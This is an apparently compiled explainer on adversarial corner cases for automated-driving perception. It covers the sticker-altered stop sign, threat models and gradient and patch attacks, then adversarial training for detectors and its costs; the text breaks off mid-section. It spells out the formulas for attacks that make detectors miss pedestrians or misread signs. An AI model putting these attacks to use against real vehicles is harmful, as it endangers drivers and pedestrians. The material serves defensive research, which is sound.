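# Defending driving perception against adversarial corner cases: adversarial training, robust optimisation and anomaly detection

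## What is an adversarial corner case?

Automated vehicles use machine-learning models to work out from cameras and other sensors which objects are on the road and where they are. Developers train these models on recorded driving, and the models usually work less well in situations that do not resemble the recordings. A *corner case* is a driving situation or input that is rare in the training data and likely to make the model fail. An *adversarial corner case* is one that an attacker or a search algorithm has chosen because the model fails on it.

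The standard example is a stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real sign. The stickers look like graffiti to a driver, but the team's own road-sign classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45". The final version of the study came out in 2018 and its network was tiny by present standards, so the numerical results are out of date. Most of the terms in the later literature are still easiest to explain with this sign.

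### From pixels to the planner

A camera image enters the model as numbers, three colour values for each pixel. An early version of the object detector YOLO takes images of 448 by 448 pixels, or 602,112 numbers. Many vehicles also use radar and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Tesla leaves both out and relies on cameras, according to *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025).

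A perception model's output depends on its task. A classifier gives one label to a whole image. An object detector also has to find the objects, so it outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. As Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, developers commonly treat placing a box as a regression problem, with the coordinates as continuous outputs. A segmentation model labels every pixel (road, pavement, cyclist), and a depth model gives every pixel a distance.

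The planner, which is the software that chooses path and speed, typically works from these outputs and not from the image itself. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner receives no information that the pedestrian is there. A box around nothing can trigger braking on an empty motorway, and a distance estimate ten metres too long can make the vehicle start braking ten metres too late. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues note that perception outputs feed planning and control with little or no human oversight, and that later stages such as sensor fusion and trajectory optimisation can amplify an error. In end-to-end systems, where one network maps camera images straight to driving actions, there may be no intermediate list of objects for an engineer to inspect.

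A perception model's errors can also be corrected before they affect how the car drives. Tracking software may keep tracking a pedestrian through two frames in which the detector draws no box, and Eykholt and colleagues expected vehicles to take a majority vote over several frames before acting on a sign.

### Corner cases by level

Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, gave an early definition, under which a corner case exists when a relevant object that the system could not predict appears in a relevant location. This covers a child running into the road, but hardly a dirty windscreen or snowfall. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, use a broader scheme of five levels, ordered by how complex detection should be in theory, and give driving examples for each.

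| Level | What departs from the expected | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Sensor values, in a few pixels or across the image | Sunlight at the end of a tunnel overexposes the picture |
| Domain | The general look or layout of the surroundings | A car from continental Europe leaves the Channel Tunnel and meets left-hand traffic |
| Object | The kind of object | A bear stands in a residential street |
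| Scene | The place or number of familiar objects | A storm has blown a tree onto the road |
| Scenario | The course of events over several images | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked construction trailer |

This scheme covers cameras only. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) extended it to radar and LiDAR and added a "method layer" for failures caused by the model. The altered stop sign shows why this layer is useful. The sign is a familiar object in its usual place, the light is good, and a human driver has no trouble recognising it, so none of the five rows of the table fully explains the failure.

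A different complaint comes from Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. Schemes like the one above collect situations that people find odd or difficult, without checking what the training data contain. A traffic jam counts as an anomaly in that tradition, and yet, as Schmidt and colleagues point out, the conditional-automation systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. They propose a definition that depends on the data alone. Write $P_D$ for the distribution of the training set $D$. A new input $x$ with correct label $y$ is a corner case if and only if

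$$P_D(x, y) \approx 0.$$

They then separate *semantic* corner cases, in which an unfamiliar object appears in an otherwise familiar image, from *covariate* ones, in which the whole image looks different (because of fog, for example) but everything in it belongs to a known class. Whether something is a corner case therefore depends on the training data, so fog stops being one for a model once its developer adds foggy images to the training set.

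The definition is cleaner than a list of examples, but it leaves out whether the model fails, and a model may handle a very rare scene well. For safety work, it matters both that a scene is rare in the data and that the model is likely to get it wrong.

### Rarity, attack and search

The risk from natural corner cases depends mostly on how often they occur. Suppose a model misreads one stop sign in 100,000, at random. A car that passes ten signs a day would misread one about every 27 years, while a fleet of 100,000 such cars would misread ten a day. A developer can weigh that rate against the likely harm, and can lower the rate by collecting more recordings of the conditions that cause the errors.

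We can learn very little about an attacker from the same sum. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, discuss the apparent paradox that a classifier can be accurate on test images even though somebody can find an adversarial example (an input altered so that the model gives a wrong output) close to nearly any of them. They give the usual explanation, that adversarial examples as a group have a tiny probability under the natural distribution of images. Wrong labels fill thin "tubes" that run near most ordinary images, and random sampling almost never lands in a tube, although an optimiser finds one easily.

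Once the attacker has put up the altered sign, how often such a sign would occur naturally no longer matters. Every car with the vulnerable model encounters it each time it uses the crossing. The limits on the damage are the effort the attack takes and how reliably it works under road conditions.

Developers also search for failures in their own models. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) lists examples, including the use of control synthesis to generate corner cases and DeepXplore, a testing tool that searches for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. Like an attacker, the developer selects inputs because the model fails on them, though without intending harm. The developer must then estimate how often those inputs would occur on the road. For example, a search in simulation may produce a cyclist who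 swerves at the wrong moment, and the developer still has to estimate how often a fleet would meet such a cyclist, if ever.

### What the attacker knows, changes and wants

Claims about robustness mean little without a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants to achieve.

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker has neither and must either query the system or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, divide query attacks further by what the system returns, since a list of confidence scores reveals more than a label alone. Eykholt and colleagues assumed white-box access. They argued that an attacker could approximate a vehicle's model by reverse engineering, and that defenders should prepare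 for a strong opponent anyway. The second argument seems better. White-box access is the right assumption for testing a defence, but the resulting success rates probably overstate what a vandal without the model could do. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows which defence is in use when designing the attack, and testing a defence only against non-adaptive attacks is a weak test.

The permitted change comes in two main forms. Much of the theory assumes that the attacker can alter every pixel, but only slightly. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one, the rule is

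$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $i$ runs over all the numbers in the image and ε is the *perturbation budget*. With ε = 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a colour value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a person will hardly notice. Other measures of distance can replace the maximum, for example the square root of the summed squares.

An attacker at the roadside cannot edit the camera's pixels one by one, but can use an *adversarial patch*, a printed or projected pattern that covers one region of the scene and can change it as strongly as ink or light allows. The patch is limited by its area rather than by how much it changes brightness, so a defence tuned to a small ε is not guaranteed to work against it. The pattern does not have to be on the object. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker for the camera.

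An attack can be *targeted*, meant to produce a particular wrong output, or *untargeted*, meant to produce any wrong output. Against a detector, it also matters whether the attacker hides a real object, which can cause a collision, or makes the detector report one that isn't there, which can cause a sudden stop in traffic. The altered stop sign was meant to be read as "Speed Limit 45", but for a car at a junction any label other than "Stop" would be dangerous.

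### Following the gradient

Training a network means computing how its loss $L$ (a number that grows as the output departs from the correct answer) changes with each weight, and then adjusting the weights to reduce it. A gradient attack keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each *pixel value*. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) then takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

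The attack raises or lowers each colour value by the full budget, whichever increases the loss.

A toy calculation shows why such small changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of 602,112 inputs by a weight of size 0.001 and sums the results, with colour values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 lets each input shift the sum by about 0.00003. If all the shifts have the same sign, the total is about 19. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 0.02. Random noise of the same strength is therefore nearly harmless.

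Real networks are not linear, and the direction that looks best at the starting image may stop being best halfway along. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps of size α and recomputing the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big).$$

The symbol Π moves any value that leaves the budget back to its edge. Yan and Yin describe PGD as the de facto choice among gradient attacks. Adversarial training runs this kind of search inside the training loop.

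A change computed for one digital image tends not to survive on a road. The sign grows and tilts in the picture as the car approaches, the light varies, the printer cannot reproduce every colour, and the camera may not register very faint differences. Physical attacks therefore look for one change δ that works on average over many views $v$:

$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[L(f(v(x+\delta)), y^*)\big],$$

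with $y^*$ as the label the attacker wants. The result is a compromise that may be weaker at any single distance than a pattern made for that distance, but keeps working as the car moves. Eykholt and colleagues took their views partly from real photographs at different distances and angles and partly from artificial crops and brightness changes, on the grounds that artificial changes alone miss some physical effects. They also gave up on invisibility and made the pattern look like vandalism.

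### What the stop sign did and did not show

The main classifier in the study distinguished 17 kinds of American road sign and reached 91% accuracy on its test set. In the stationary tests, the team photographed the sign from 15 combinations of angle and distance, from 5 to 40 feet. The abstract sticker pattern made the classifier read "Speed Limit 45" in all 15. A pattern disguised as graffiti lettering succeeded in 10, and the five failures were all at 10 feet or less, so a car would probably have classified the sign correctly once it was close, though perhaps too late to stop. For the driving tests, the team filmed from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour from about 250 feet away and checked every tenth frame. The abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. Against a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, a similar pattern succeeded in 80% of stationary views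 and 87.5% of frames.

However, the researchers had cropped each image by hand, so the classifier received only the sign. When they cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in the picture, the targeted success rate averaged 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second, although the share of wrong labels of any kind stayed at 90% and 100%.

Lu and colleagues criticised the cropping. They argued that a car needs a detector, which has to place its own boxes and does so rather inaccurately, so a pattern has to work despite shifts within the box as well as changes of distance and angle. Tight cropping followed by resizing removes most of that difficulty. The team ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on an early version of the images and videos from the stop-sign study. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

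This was part of a longer dispute. *Adversarial camera stickers* recounts that Kurakin and colleagues first showed attacks in the physical world in 2016, Lu's group then doubted that such attacks could survive realistic changes of view, and other teams responded with patterns that did. For detectors, Lu and colleagues claimed only, in October 2017, that there was no evidence yet of a successful physical attack. By December, Eykholt's group had adapted its method to the YOLO detector and reported success.

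The two results are compatible. Lu's group tested patterns optimised against a different and much smaller model, and the patterns did not transfer. That is quite weak evidence about what an attacker could do by targeting the detector from the start. The broader lesson has held up better, which is that success against one component does not show that an attack will succeed against the system around it. This lesson applies with more force to experiments on commercial cars.

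### Three measurements

*Attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the attack achieves its goal. Eykholt and colleagues counted only views in which the classifier labelled the unaltered sign correctly. If the classifier labels 18 of 20 views correctly without stickers, and with stickers it outputs the attacker's label in 15 of those 18, the rate is 15/18, or 83%.

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on what counts as success and what counts as a trial. In a test on a right-turn sign, the classifier gave the label the attackers wanted in 11 of 15 views, a targeted success rate of 73%. It also mislabelled the other four, so the untargeted rate was 100%. An attack that hides a sign in half the frames of every approach has a success rate of 50% if each frame is a trial. If each approach is a trial, and one correct detection is enough to make the car stop, the rate is zero.

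*AP50* measures the quality of a detector. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 50%. This is fairly lenient, since a box 100 pixels wide can be 33 pixels too far to the side and still count. For example, suppose a set of images contains four pedestrians and the detector outputs five boxes, which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. *Precision* is the share of boxes so far that are right, and it is 1, 1 and 3/4 when the detector finds its first, second and third pedestrian. It never finds the fourth, which scores 0. Average precision is the mean of these four values, 69%. If a patch now hides the second pedestrian, the two remaining correct boxes score 1 and 2/3, and AP50 falls to 42%. When there are several classes of object, researchers average AP50 over the classes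 and call the result mAP50.

*FPR95* is a metric for anomaly detection, where a model scores how anomalous each pixel is and flags those above a chosen threshold. It is the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones, so lower is better. Suppose a lost crate covers 10,000 pixels of a one-million-pixel image. At that threshold, the model flags 9,500 crate pixels. If it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 normal pixels, FPR95 is 5%, yet only about one in six flagged pixels belongs to the crate.

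Adversarial training trains the model on altered inputs so that it learns to answer them correctly. Distributionally robust optimisation is meant to keep the model's average error low even if the mix of scenes on the road is worse than the mix in the training data. Anomaly and attack detection are meant to recognise inputs on which the vehicle should not trust the model's answer.

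## How does adversarial training work, and what does it cost?

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the recorded images as small as possible. In adversarial training, an attack first alters every image as harmfully as the perturbation budget allows, and the developer minimises the average loss on the altered images. With θ for the weights and δ for the change to an image $x$ whose correct answer is $y$, the objective is

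$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximisation represents an attacker changing an image to raise the model's loss as much as possible, and the outer minimisation represents the developer training the model to lower that worst-case loss. Distributionally robust optimisation has the same min-max form, but its maximum is taken over data distributions instead of changes to single images.

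### One training step

For a deep network, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the training program approximates it. It draws a batch of images, holds the weights fixed and runs PGD on the pixels, typically for one to twenty steps. Then it holds the altered images fixed, keeps their original labels and updates the weights to reduce the loss, as in ordinary training. It discards the altered images after the update. Images altered in advance would soon become less effective, because every update changes the weights, and the worst pixel changes for the old weights may raise the loss only slightly for the new ones.

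A model with two inputs can illustrate the effect on the weights. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. With weights (2, −1), the input (1, 1), which does show a pedestrian, scores 2 − 1 = 1. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.4, the most damaging attack lowers the first and raises the second. The input becomes (0.6, 1.4) and the score falls to 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, so the model misses the pedestrian. A model with weights (1, 0) also scores 1 on the original input, but the attacker can lower that score only to 0.6. In general, if each input can change by up to ε, the attacker can lower a linear model's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the first model and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the second.

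One training step from the weights (2, −1) shows how adversarial training differs from ordinary training. The step uses the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-s})$ for a score $s$ and a learning rate of 1. Ordinary training uses the input (1, 1) and raises both weights by 0.27. The sum of the absolute weights stays at 3, so the attacker can still lower the score by as much as before, and the worst-case score rises to 0.34 only because the clean score has risen to 1.54. Adversarial training uses the input (0.6, 1.4) instead, which raises the first weight by 0.33 and the second, whose input the attacker had increased, by 0.77. The new weights are (2.33, −0.23), the sum of their absolute values falls to 2.56, and the worst-case score rises to 1.08.

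### Two losses in one detector

An object detector's loss has two terms for each of the $K$ objects in the image. With $C_k$ for the error in the label of object $k$ and $B_k$ for the error in the coordinates of its box, the total is

$$L_d = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(C_k + B_k\big).$$

An attacker can try to raise either term or both.

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, found that an attack on either the classification loss or the box loss also damages the other task, since the two tasks share most of the network. However, the gradients of the two losses often conflict. Brightening a pixel may raise the classification loss but lower the box loss, so the effects partly cancel in a one-step attack on the sum. Their method, MTD ("multi-task domain"), makes two altered copies of each image, one to attack each loss, and trains on whichever copy has the higher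 total loss.

They tested it mainly on SSD, a fast detector that predicts labels and boxes in a single pass, using PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs covering 20 object classes, from cars to sofas. Under an attack on the classification loss, the undefended SSD scored 1.5 AP50 (a mean over classes, as are the other detector scores below). Training on the summed loss raised the score to 18.3, and MTD raised it to 29.1. On clean images, the scores were 72.1 without defence, 38.7 with the summed loss and 48.0 with MTD.

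A second difficulty is that one object or class can dominate the summed loss. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021) pointed out in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* that the attack then concentrates on that object and leaves others in the image nearly untouched, so the model gets little adversarial training on them. Their variant, CWAT, caps each object's loss, averages the losses within each class, and then averages across classes. In a street scene with nine cars and one cyclist, the cyclist counts for a tenth of the ordinary loss and half of the class-weighted loss.

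The weighting made almost no difference on VOC, probably because most of its images contain few classes. On MS-COCO, which is larger and has 80 classes and more crowded scenes, CWAT scored 14.2 under the classification attack, compared with 13.0 for MTD and 10.0 for a version that capped the losses without weighting the classes. Protection still varied between classes. Under the class-weighted attack on VOC, Chen and colleagues measured 43.5 for cars, 31.6 for people and 3.3 for cows.

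### The same test for every defence

Each of these studies used its own attack settings, which turned out to matter a great deal. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023, revised 2025) re-evaluated the defences under one stronger protocol. The attacker has white-box access, a budget of ε = 8/255 and 20 PGD steps, each a quarter of the budget. Earlier work had used steps as large as the whole budget, which Li and colleagues found made the attack weaker. They attacked the classification loss, the box loss, and a class-weighted sum of the two.

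Besides SSD they trained Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then labels them, and gave it larger images. These are its AP50 scores on the 4,952 test images of VOC:

| Training of Faster R-CNN | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, detector's own loss | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
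| Adversarial, MTD | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
| Adversarial, CWAT | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| Own loss, robust backbone and new fine-tuning | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |
| MTD, robust backbone and new fine-tuning | 70.0 | 30.8 | 51.4 | 33.2 |
| CWAT, robust backbone and new fine-tuning | 69.0 | 32.2 | 51.7 | 33.7 |

The undefended detector finds almost nothing under attack. Adversarial training helps, but training on the detector's own loss works about as well as the special losses in MTD and CWAT, with or without the new backbone. Zhang and Wang's argument about conflicting gradients may well be right for the single-step attacks they trained on. The conflict seems to matter less over several small steps, though Li and colleagues did not test that explanation directly.

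### Why the backbone matters

A detector's *backbone* is the part of the network that turns pixels into general visual features, which the remaining modules use to draw and label boxes. Developers usually start with a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet, a set of more than a million labelled photographs, and then fine-tune the whole detector on their own smaller dataset. Earlier defences used an ordinary backbone and added adversarial examples only during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues instead started with a backbone that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet.

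The backbone accounts for about 10 of the 13 points gained under the classification attack (from 19.0 to 32.2) and about 6 of the 11 points gained on clean images. With the backbone as the only change, the detector scores 64.7 clean and 29.0 attacked. The last rows of the table also use AdamW instead of SGD and a tenth of the normal learning rate for the backbone. The lower rate matters because fine-tuning can erase what the backbone has learned. When the team used AdamW with the full learning rate, the detector scored only 54.2 clean and 21.2 attacked, little better than with an ordinary backbone.

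Part of the explanation is that adversarial training needs many more examples than ordinary training to reach a given level of performance, and detection datasets are small (VOC has 16,551 training images). Longer training doesn't make up for the shortage. Li and colleagues extended adversarial training to ten times the usual length with an ordinary backbone, and scores rose only slightly before levelling off.

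A layer's position in the network probably matters too. A small change to the pixels tends to grow as it passes through the network, so if the early layers amplify it, the later ones receive badly distorted features. To check this, the team split an image classifier into two halves of roughly equal size and adversarially trained only one of them. Accuracy under a PGD attack was 38.6% when the early half was trained this way and 9.9% when the late half was. The experiment covered one network on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, so it is only supporting evidence.

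Results on MS-COCO, with a budget of 4/255, were similar. Three quite different types of detector with the same robust backbone scored between 25.2 and 27.7 under the classification attack. Switching to a more modern backbone, itself more robust on ImageNet, raised all three scores to about 32, a larger gain than changing the detector gave.

But *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that, for backbones trained on unlabelled images without adversarial training, robustness in ImageNet classification did not necessarily carry over to detection. Using a public backbone also helps attackers. The thesis *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) describes attacks that were computed from the shared backbone alone and were nearly as effective as white-box attacks. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples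 transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone than between detectors with different ones. A developer who starts from public weights should probably assume that attackers have them too.

### How AARD fell from 41.5 to 0.7

The most striking result of the re-evaluation concerns RobustDet (called AARD by Li and colleagues), a defence that had looked much better than MTD or CWAT. In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) reported that when an adversarially trained detector learned from a batch of clean images, its loss on most altered images rose, and that learning from altered images raised its loss on most clean ones. They concluded that one set of weights could not work well for both kinds of image. RobustDet therefore includes a small extra network, the discriminator, that estimates whether an image is clean or altered. The discriminator's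 output determines how the detector mixes several sets of convolution weights, so that clean and altered images pass through largely different filters.

Dong and colleagues reported 75.4 AP50 on clean VOC images with SSD, only 2.1 points below the undefended detector, and 41.5 under the classification attack. Because the discriminator could also be attacked, they trained it with an additional loss to make it more robust. They also varied the number of PGD steps and tried two attacks designed for detectors, and the defence still seemed to work.

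Li and colleagues took the released code and weights, kept the perturbation budget at 8/255 and changed only the attack's step size, from 8/255 to 2/255. Under the classification attack, the released model's AP50 was 0.7, lower than the undefended SSD's 1.3 in the same test.

They attribute this to the discriminator recognising only large changes, so an attack made of several small updates went undetected. If every step shifts a colour value by 8 and the attack starts from the original image, the value can only end up 8 lower, unchanged or 8 higher. Steps of 2 also allow values in between. A discriminator trained only on the coarser pattern may learn to detect that coarseness. When it mistakes an altered image for a clean one, the detector uses its filters for clean images, which resist attacks about as well as an ordinary detector does. On this reading, the tiny loss of clean accuracy was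 a warning sign, because AARD was still more or less a standard SSD on clean images.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still reports that RobustDet scores higher than MTD and CWAT on both clean and adversarial images. This is true of the original 2022 figures but not of the corrected ones, which use the smaller step size.

### Computing time

An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps in the inner loop needs ten more of each before it updates the weights, so training takes about eleven times as long. That is a serious increase for a detector that already occupies eight graphics cards for days. Zhang and Wang limited the extra computation by taking a single FGSM step for each of the two losses.

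FreeAT, short for "free" adversarial training, avoids most of the extra passes because a single backward pass can produce the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. Standard adversarial training uses only one of these gradients per pass, while FreeAT uses both to update the weights and the perturbation at the same time. It repeats this $m$ times on each batch, and the developer divides the number of epochs (passes through the dataset) by $m$ to keep the total constant. With $m = 4$, a schedule of 24 epochs becomes 6 epochs with four repeats of each batch, which takes about as much computation as ordinary training. However, the perturbation is always slightly out of date, because its gradient was computed before the latest change to the weights.

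In practice this seems to matter very little. Li and colleagues got the 69.7 and 32.2 in the table using FreeAT with $m = 4$. Full ten-step PGD training with the same backbone gave 68.9 and 32.4 and took about ten times as much computation.

Adversarial pre-training of the backbone takes an estimated three to four times as much computation as ordinary pre-training, but several groups have published such backbones for developers to download. The finished detector has the same structure as one trained without adversarial examples, so it needs no extra computation in the vehicle and runs at the same speed.

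### Clean accuracy

The loss of accuracy on clean (unattacked) images is harder to remove. On VOC, plain adversarial training lowers Faster R-CNN's score on these images from 80.4 to 58.5, and the robust backbone with the new fine-tuning raises it only to 69.7. The lower accuracy would affect a vehicle in every frame, even if no one ever attacked it.

As a rough calculation, suppose a fraction $p$ of all images were under the classification attack and the rest were clean, and treat AP50 as if it were a simple average over images. The detector that scores 69.7 on clean images and 32.2 under attack does better overall than the undefended one when $32.1\,p$ exceeds $10.7\,(1-p)$, which happens above $p = 25\%$. For plain adversarial training, the threshold is 54%. No road has anywhere near that many attacked frames. A developer may still reasonably give up some everyday accuracy to avoid a reliable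 way of causing crashes, though the everyday losses also include missed pedestrians.

Developers can choose a milder version. With $m = 2$ instead of 4, FreeAT scored 75.7 on clean inputs and 25.7 on attacked ones, and the break-even point drops to about 16%. Both scores were worse with $m = 6$ than with $m = 4$, so more adversarial training doesn't always increase robustness.

Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) traces the view that it is to Tsipras and colleagues, who showed that accuracy and robustness conflict inherently for certain data distributions, and to Ilyas and colleagues, who blamed features that predict the label well but that small perturbations can alter. In an invented example of this conflict, one visual cue gives the right answer for 95% of images, and an attacker cannot change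 it. A second cue is always right, but is so faint that the attacker can always reverse it. A model that relies on the faint cue gets 100% on clean images and close to 0% under attack, while one that relies on the strong cue gets 95% on both. When the cues disagree, the image looks the same whether the strong cue is wrong or an attacker has reversed the faint one, so no amount of training can achieve both 100% on clean images and 95% under attack.

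Road scenes may not be like this. If every colour value in an image shifts by up to 8 out of 255, a driver still sees the same pedestrian in the same place, so some cues must survive the attack and be good enough to drive by. If so, much of the measured loss comes from too little data or poor training methods, and more data or better methods should shrink it. The backbone study supports this view, since robust pre-training raised the clean and attacked scores together, which shows that the earlier detectors were far from a fundamental limit. *Sparse Fine-Tuning* also lists methods that use extra unlabelled images to improve the trade-off.

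*FrameShield* (2025), on detecting anomalies in video, is less encouraging and calls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness inherent to adversarial training. It also tried TRADES, a widely used loss that balances clean accuracy against stability near each image, but this only shifted the trade-off, with slightly better clean accuracy and noticeably worse robustness. An older approach, from *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021), keeps separate normalisation layers for clean and altered images during training. Newer proposals include *Robust Alignment* (2026), whose subtitle gives its aim as harmonising accuracy and robustness.

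The clearest recent measurement comes from a neighbouring task, visual place recognition, in which a model works out where a photograph was taken by matching it to a stored collection. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) followed two pretrained models through training and recorded how often the best match was correct. After three epochs, plain adversarial training had reduced their accuracy on clean images by 9.5 and 6.9 points, compared with 2.2 and 1.4 for the new method. If a developer accepts a loss of at most 5 points, the new method reaches 47.3% and 55.3% accuracy under attack, while plain training produces no version within that limit. Plain training overtakes the new method once the loss of clean accuracy reaches 13 to 14 points, and peaks at 56.1% and 58.3% under attack. Better training thus achieves the first gains in robustness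 with much less loss of clean accuracy, but the last few points still require a large loss. Much the same is probably true of detectors, though nobody seems to have plotted the curve for them in this detail.

### Where the figures stand in 2026

Newer detectors are no safer by default. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) attacked an undefended DETR, a transformer-based detector, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. The attack reduced DETR's score on MS-COCO from 42.1 to 0.97. This score is stricter than AP50 because it averages over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%.

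Li and colleagues still appear to have the best results for defended detectors under their protocol. On VOC, they report about 32 AP50 under attack at 8/255 and 69.7 on clean images. On MS-COCO, they report 33.3 under attack at 4/255 and 56.5 on clean images. They achieved the MS-COCO result by enlarging the backbone of Faster R-CNN and slimming the rest, which kept the speed at about 25 images a second. An undefended Faster R-CNN with an older backbone scores 62.2 on the same clean images and would probably score higher with the newer one, so the defence likely lowers clean AP50 by more than 6 points.

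For driving, that detector's weakness on small objects is more worrying than its total score, because a distant pedestrian looks small to the camera. Under attack, it scored 30.0 on the stricter measure for large objects and 7.8 for small ones. The attacks mostly made the detectors miss objects or report objects where there was only background.

Comparison with later work is difficult because test conditions differ. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of existing models, uses a perturbation limit of 8/255 on MS-COCO and found only two detection methods trained on VOC. *PBCAT* (2025) trains against patches and reports 58.0 AP50 for one detector under a standard patch attack, compared with 53.9 without a defence.

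A newer approach changes the network itself. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) rebuilt SSD so that most of its layers cannot enlarge a difference between two inputs. If no layer can enlarge a difference, neither can the whole stack, so this addresses the amplification problem directly. In the linear example, it would mean capping the size of the weights. A single setting in the training loss controls how much clean accuracy the detector gives up. After adversarial training, the rebuilt detector scored up to 15 mAP50 points higher on VOC than an ordinary SSD trained the same way, when tested on attacks not used in training. On KITTI, a set of real driving scenes, Lébé and colleagues report better robustness with clean performance largely intact.

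This method's evaluation limits the attacker by the square root of the summed squared changes, so its scores cannot be ranked with those from attacks limited by the largest change. The design also rules out starting from ordinary pretrained weights, although pre-training produced the largest gains in the backbone study. It is unclear whether this design can be combined with pre-training. The method leaves the box-drawing module unconstrained and does not yet extend to transformers.

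Nearly all the figures above come from tests on general photographs, with attacks much like those used in training. *AdROD* (2026), which tests defences for driving, found that adversarially trained detectors became less robust when the attack changed.

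## Does adversarial training protect against attacks it was not trained on?

Adversarial training often gives only partial protection, or none, against attacks it was not trained on. It lowers the loss on the input changes that its inner loop produces, but its objective does not reward resistance to others. This probably explains why the detectors in *AdROD* became less robust when the attack changed.

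Training against small changes to every input can favour a model that a patch can fool. In the two-input model from the previous section, the input (1.2, 1), which contains a pedestrian, scores 1.2 with weights (1, 0) and 1.1 with weights (0.5, 0.5). An attacker who can change both inputs by up to 0.4 lowers these scores to 0.8 and 0.7, so training against this attacker favours (1, 0). A patch can change only one input, but by as much as 1.5. With weights (1, 0), the score can fall to −0.3, and the model misses the pedestrian. The model with weights (0.5, 0.5) relies on each input only half as much, so its score falls no lower than 0.35 and it still reports the pedestrian.

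For a linear model, how much small changes to every input can lower the score depends on the sum of the absolute weights. A change of size $c$ to one input can lower the score by at most $c$ times the largest absolute weight. Training can reduce either the sum or the largest absolute weight without reducing the other.

The obvious remedy is to train on several attacks at once. If attack $k$ makes the change $\delta_k$, the developer minimises the average loss over $K$ attacks:

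$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_k),\, y\big)\Big].$$

In the example, the average logistic loss over the two attacks is 0.61 for (1, 0) and 0.47 for (0.5, 0.5), so training on the mixture selects the model that withstands both. That model scores slightly lower under small changes (0.7 instead of 0.8). Training on a mixture usually involves this kind of compromise, and it still gives no assurance about an attack that the developer left out.

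### Stop signs and following distances

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested transfer between attacks on two driving models. One was YOLOv8, a later version of the YOLO detector, which they set up to find only stop signs. The other model, the main network of Comma.ai's driver-assistance system OpenPilot, estimates the distance to the car ahead.

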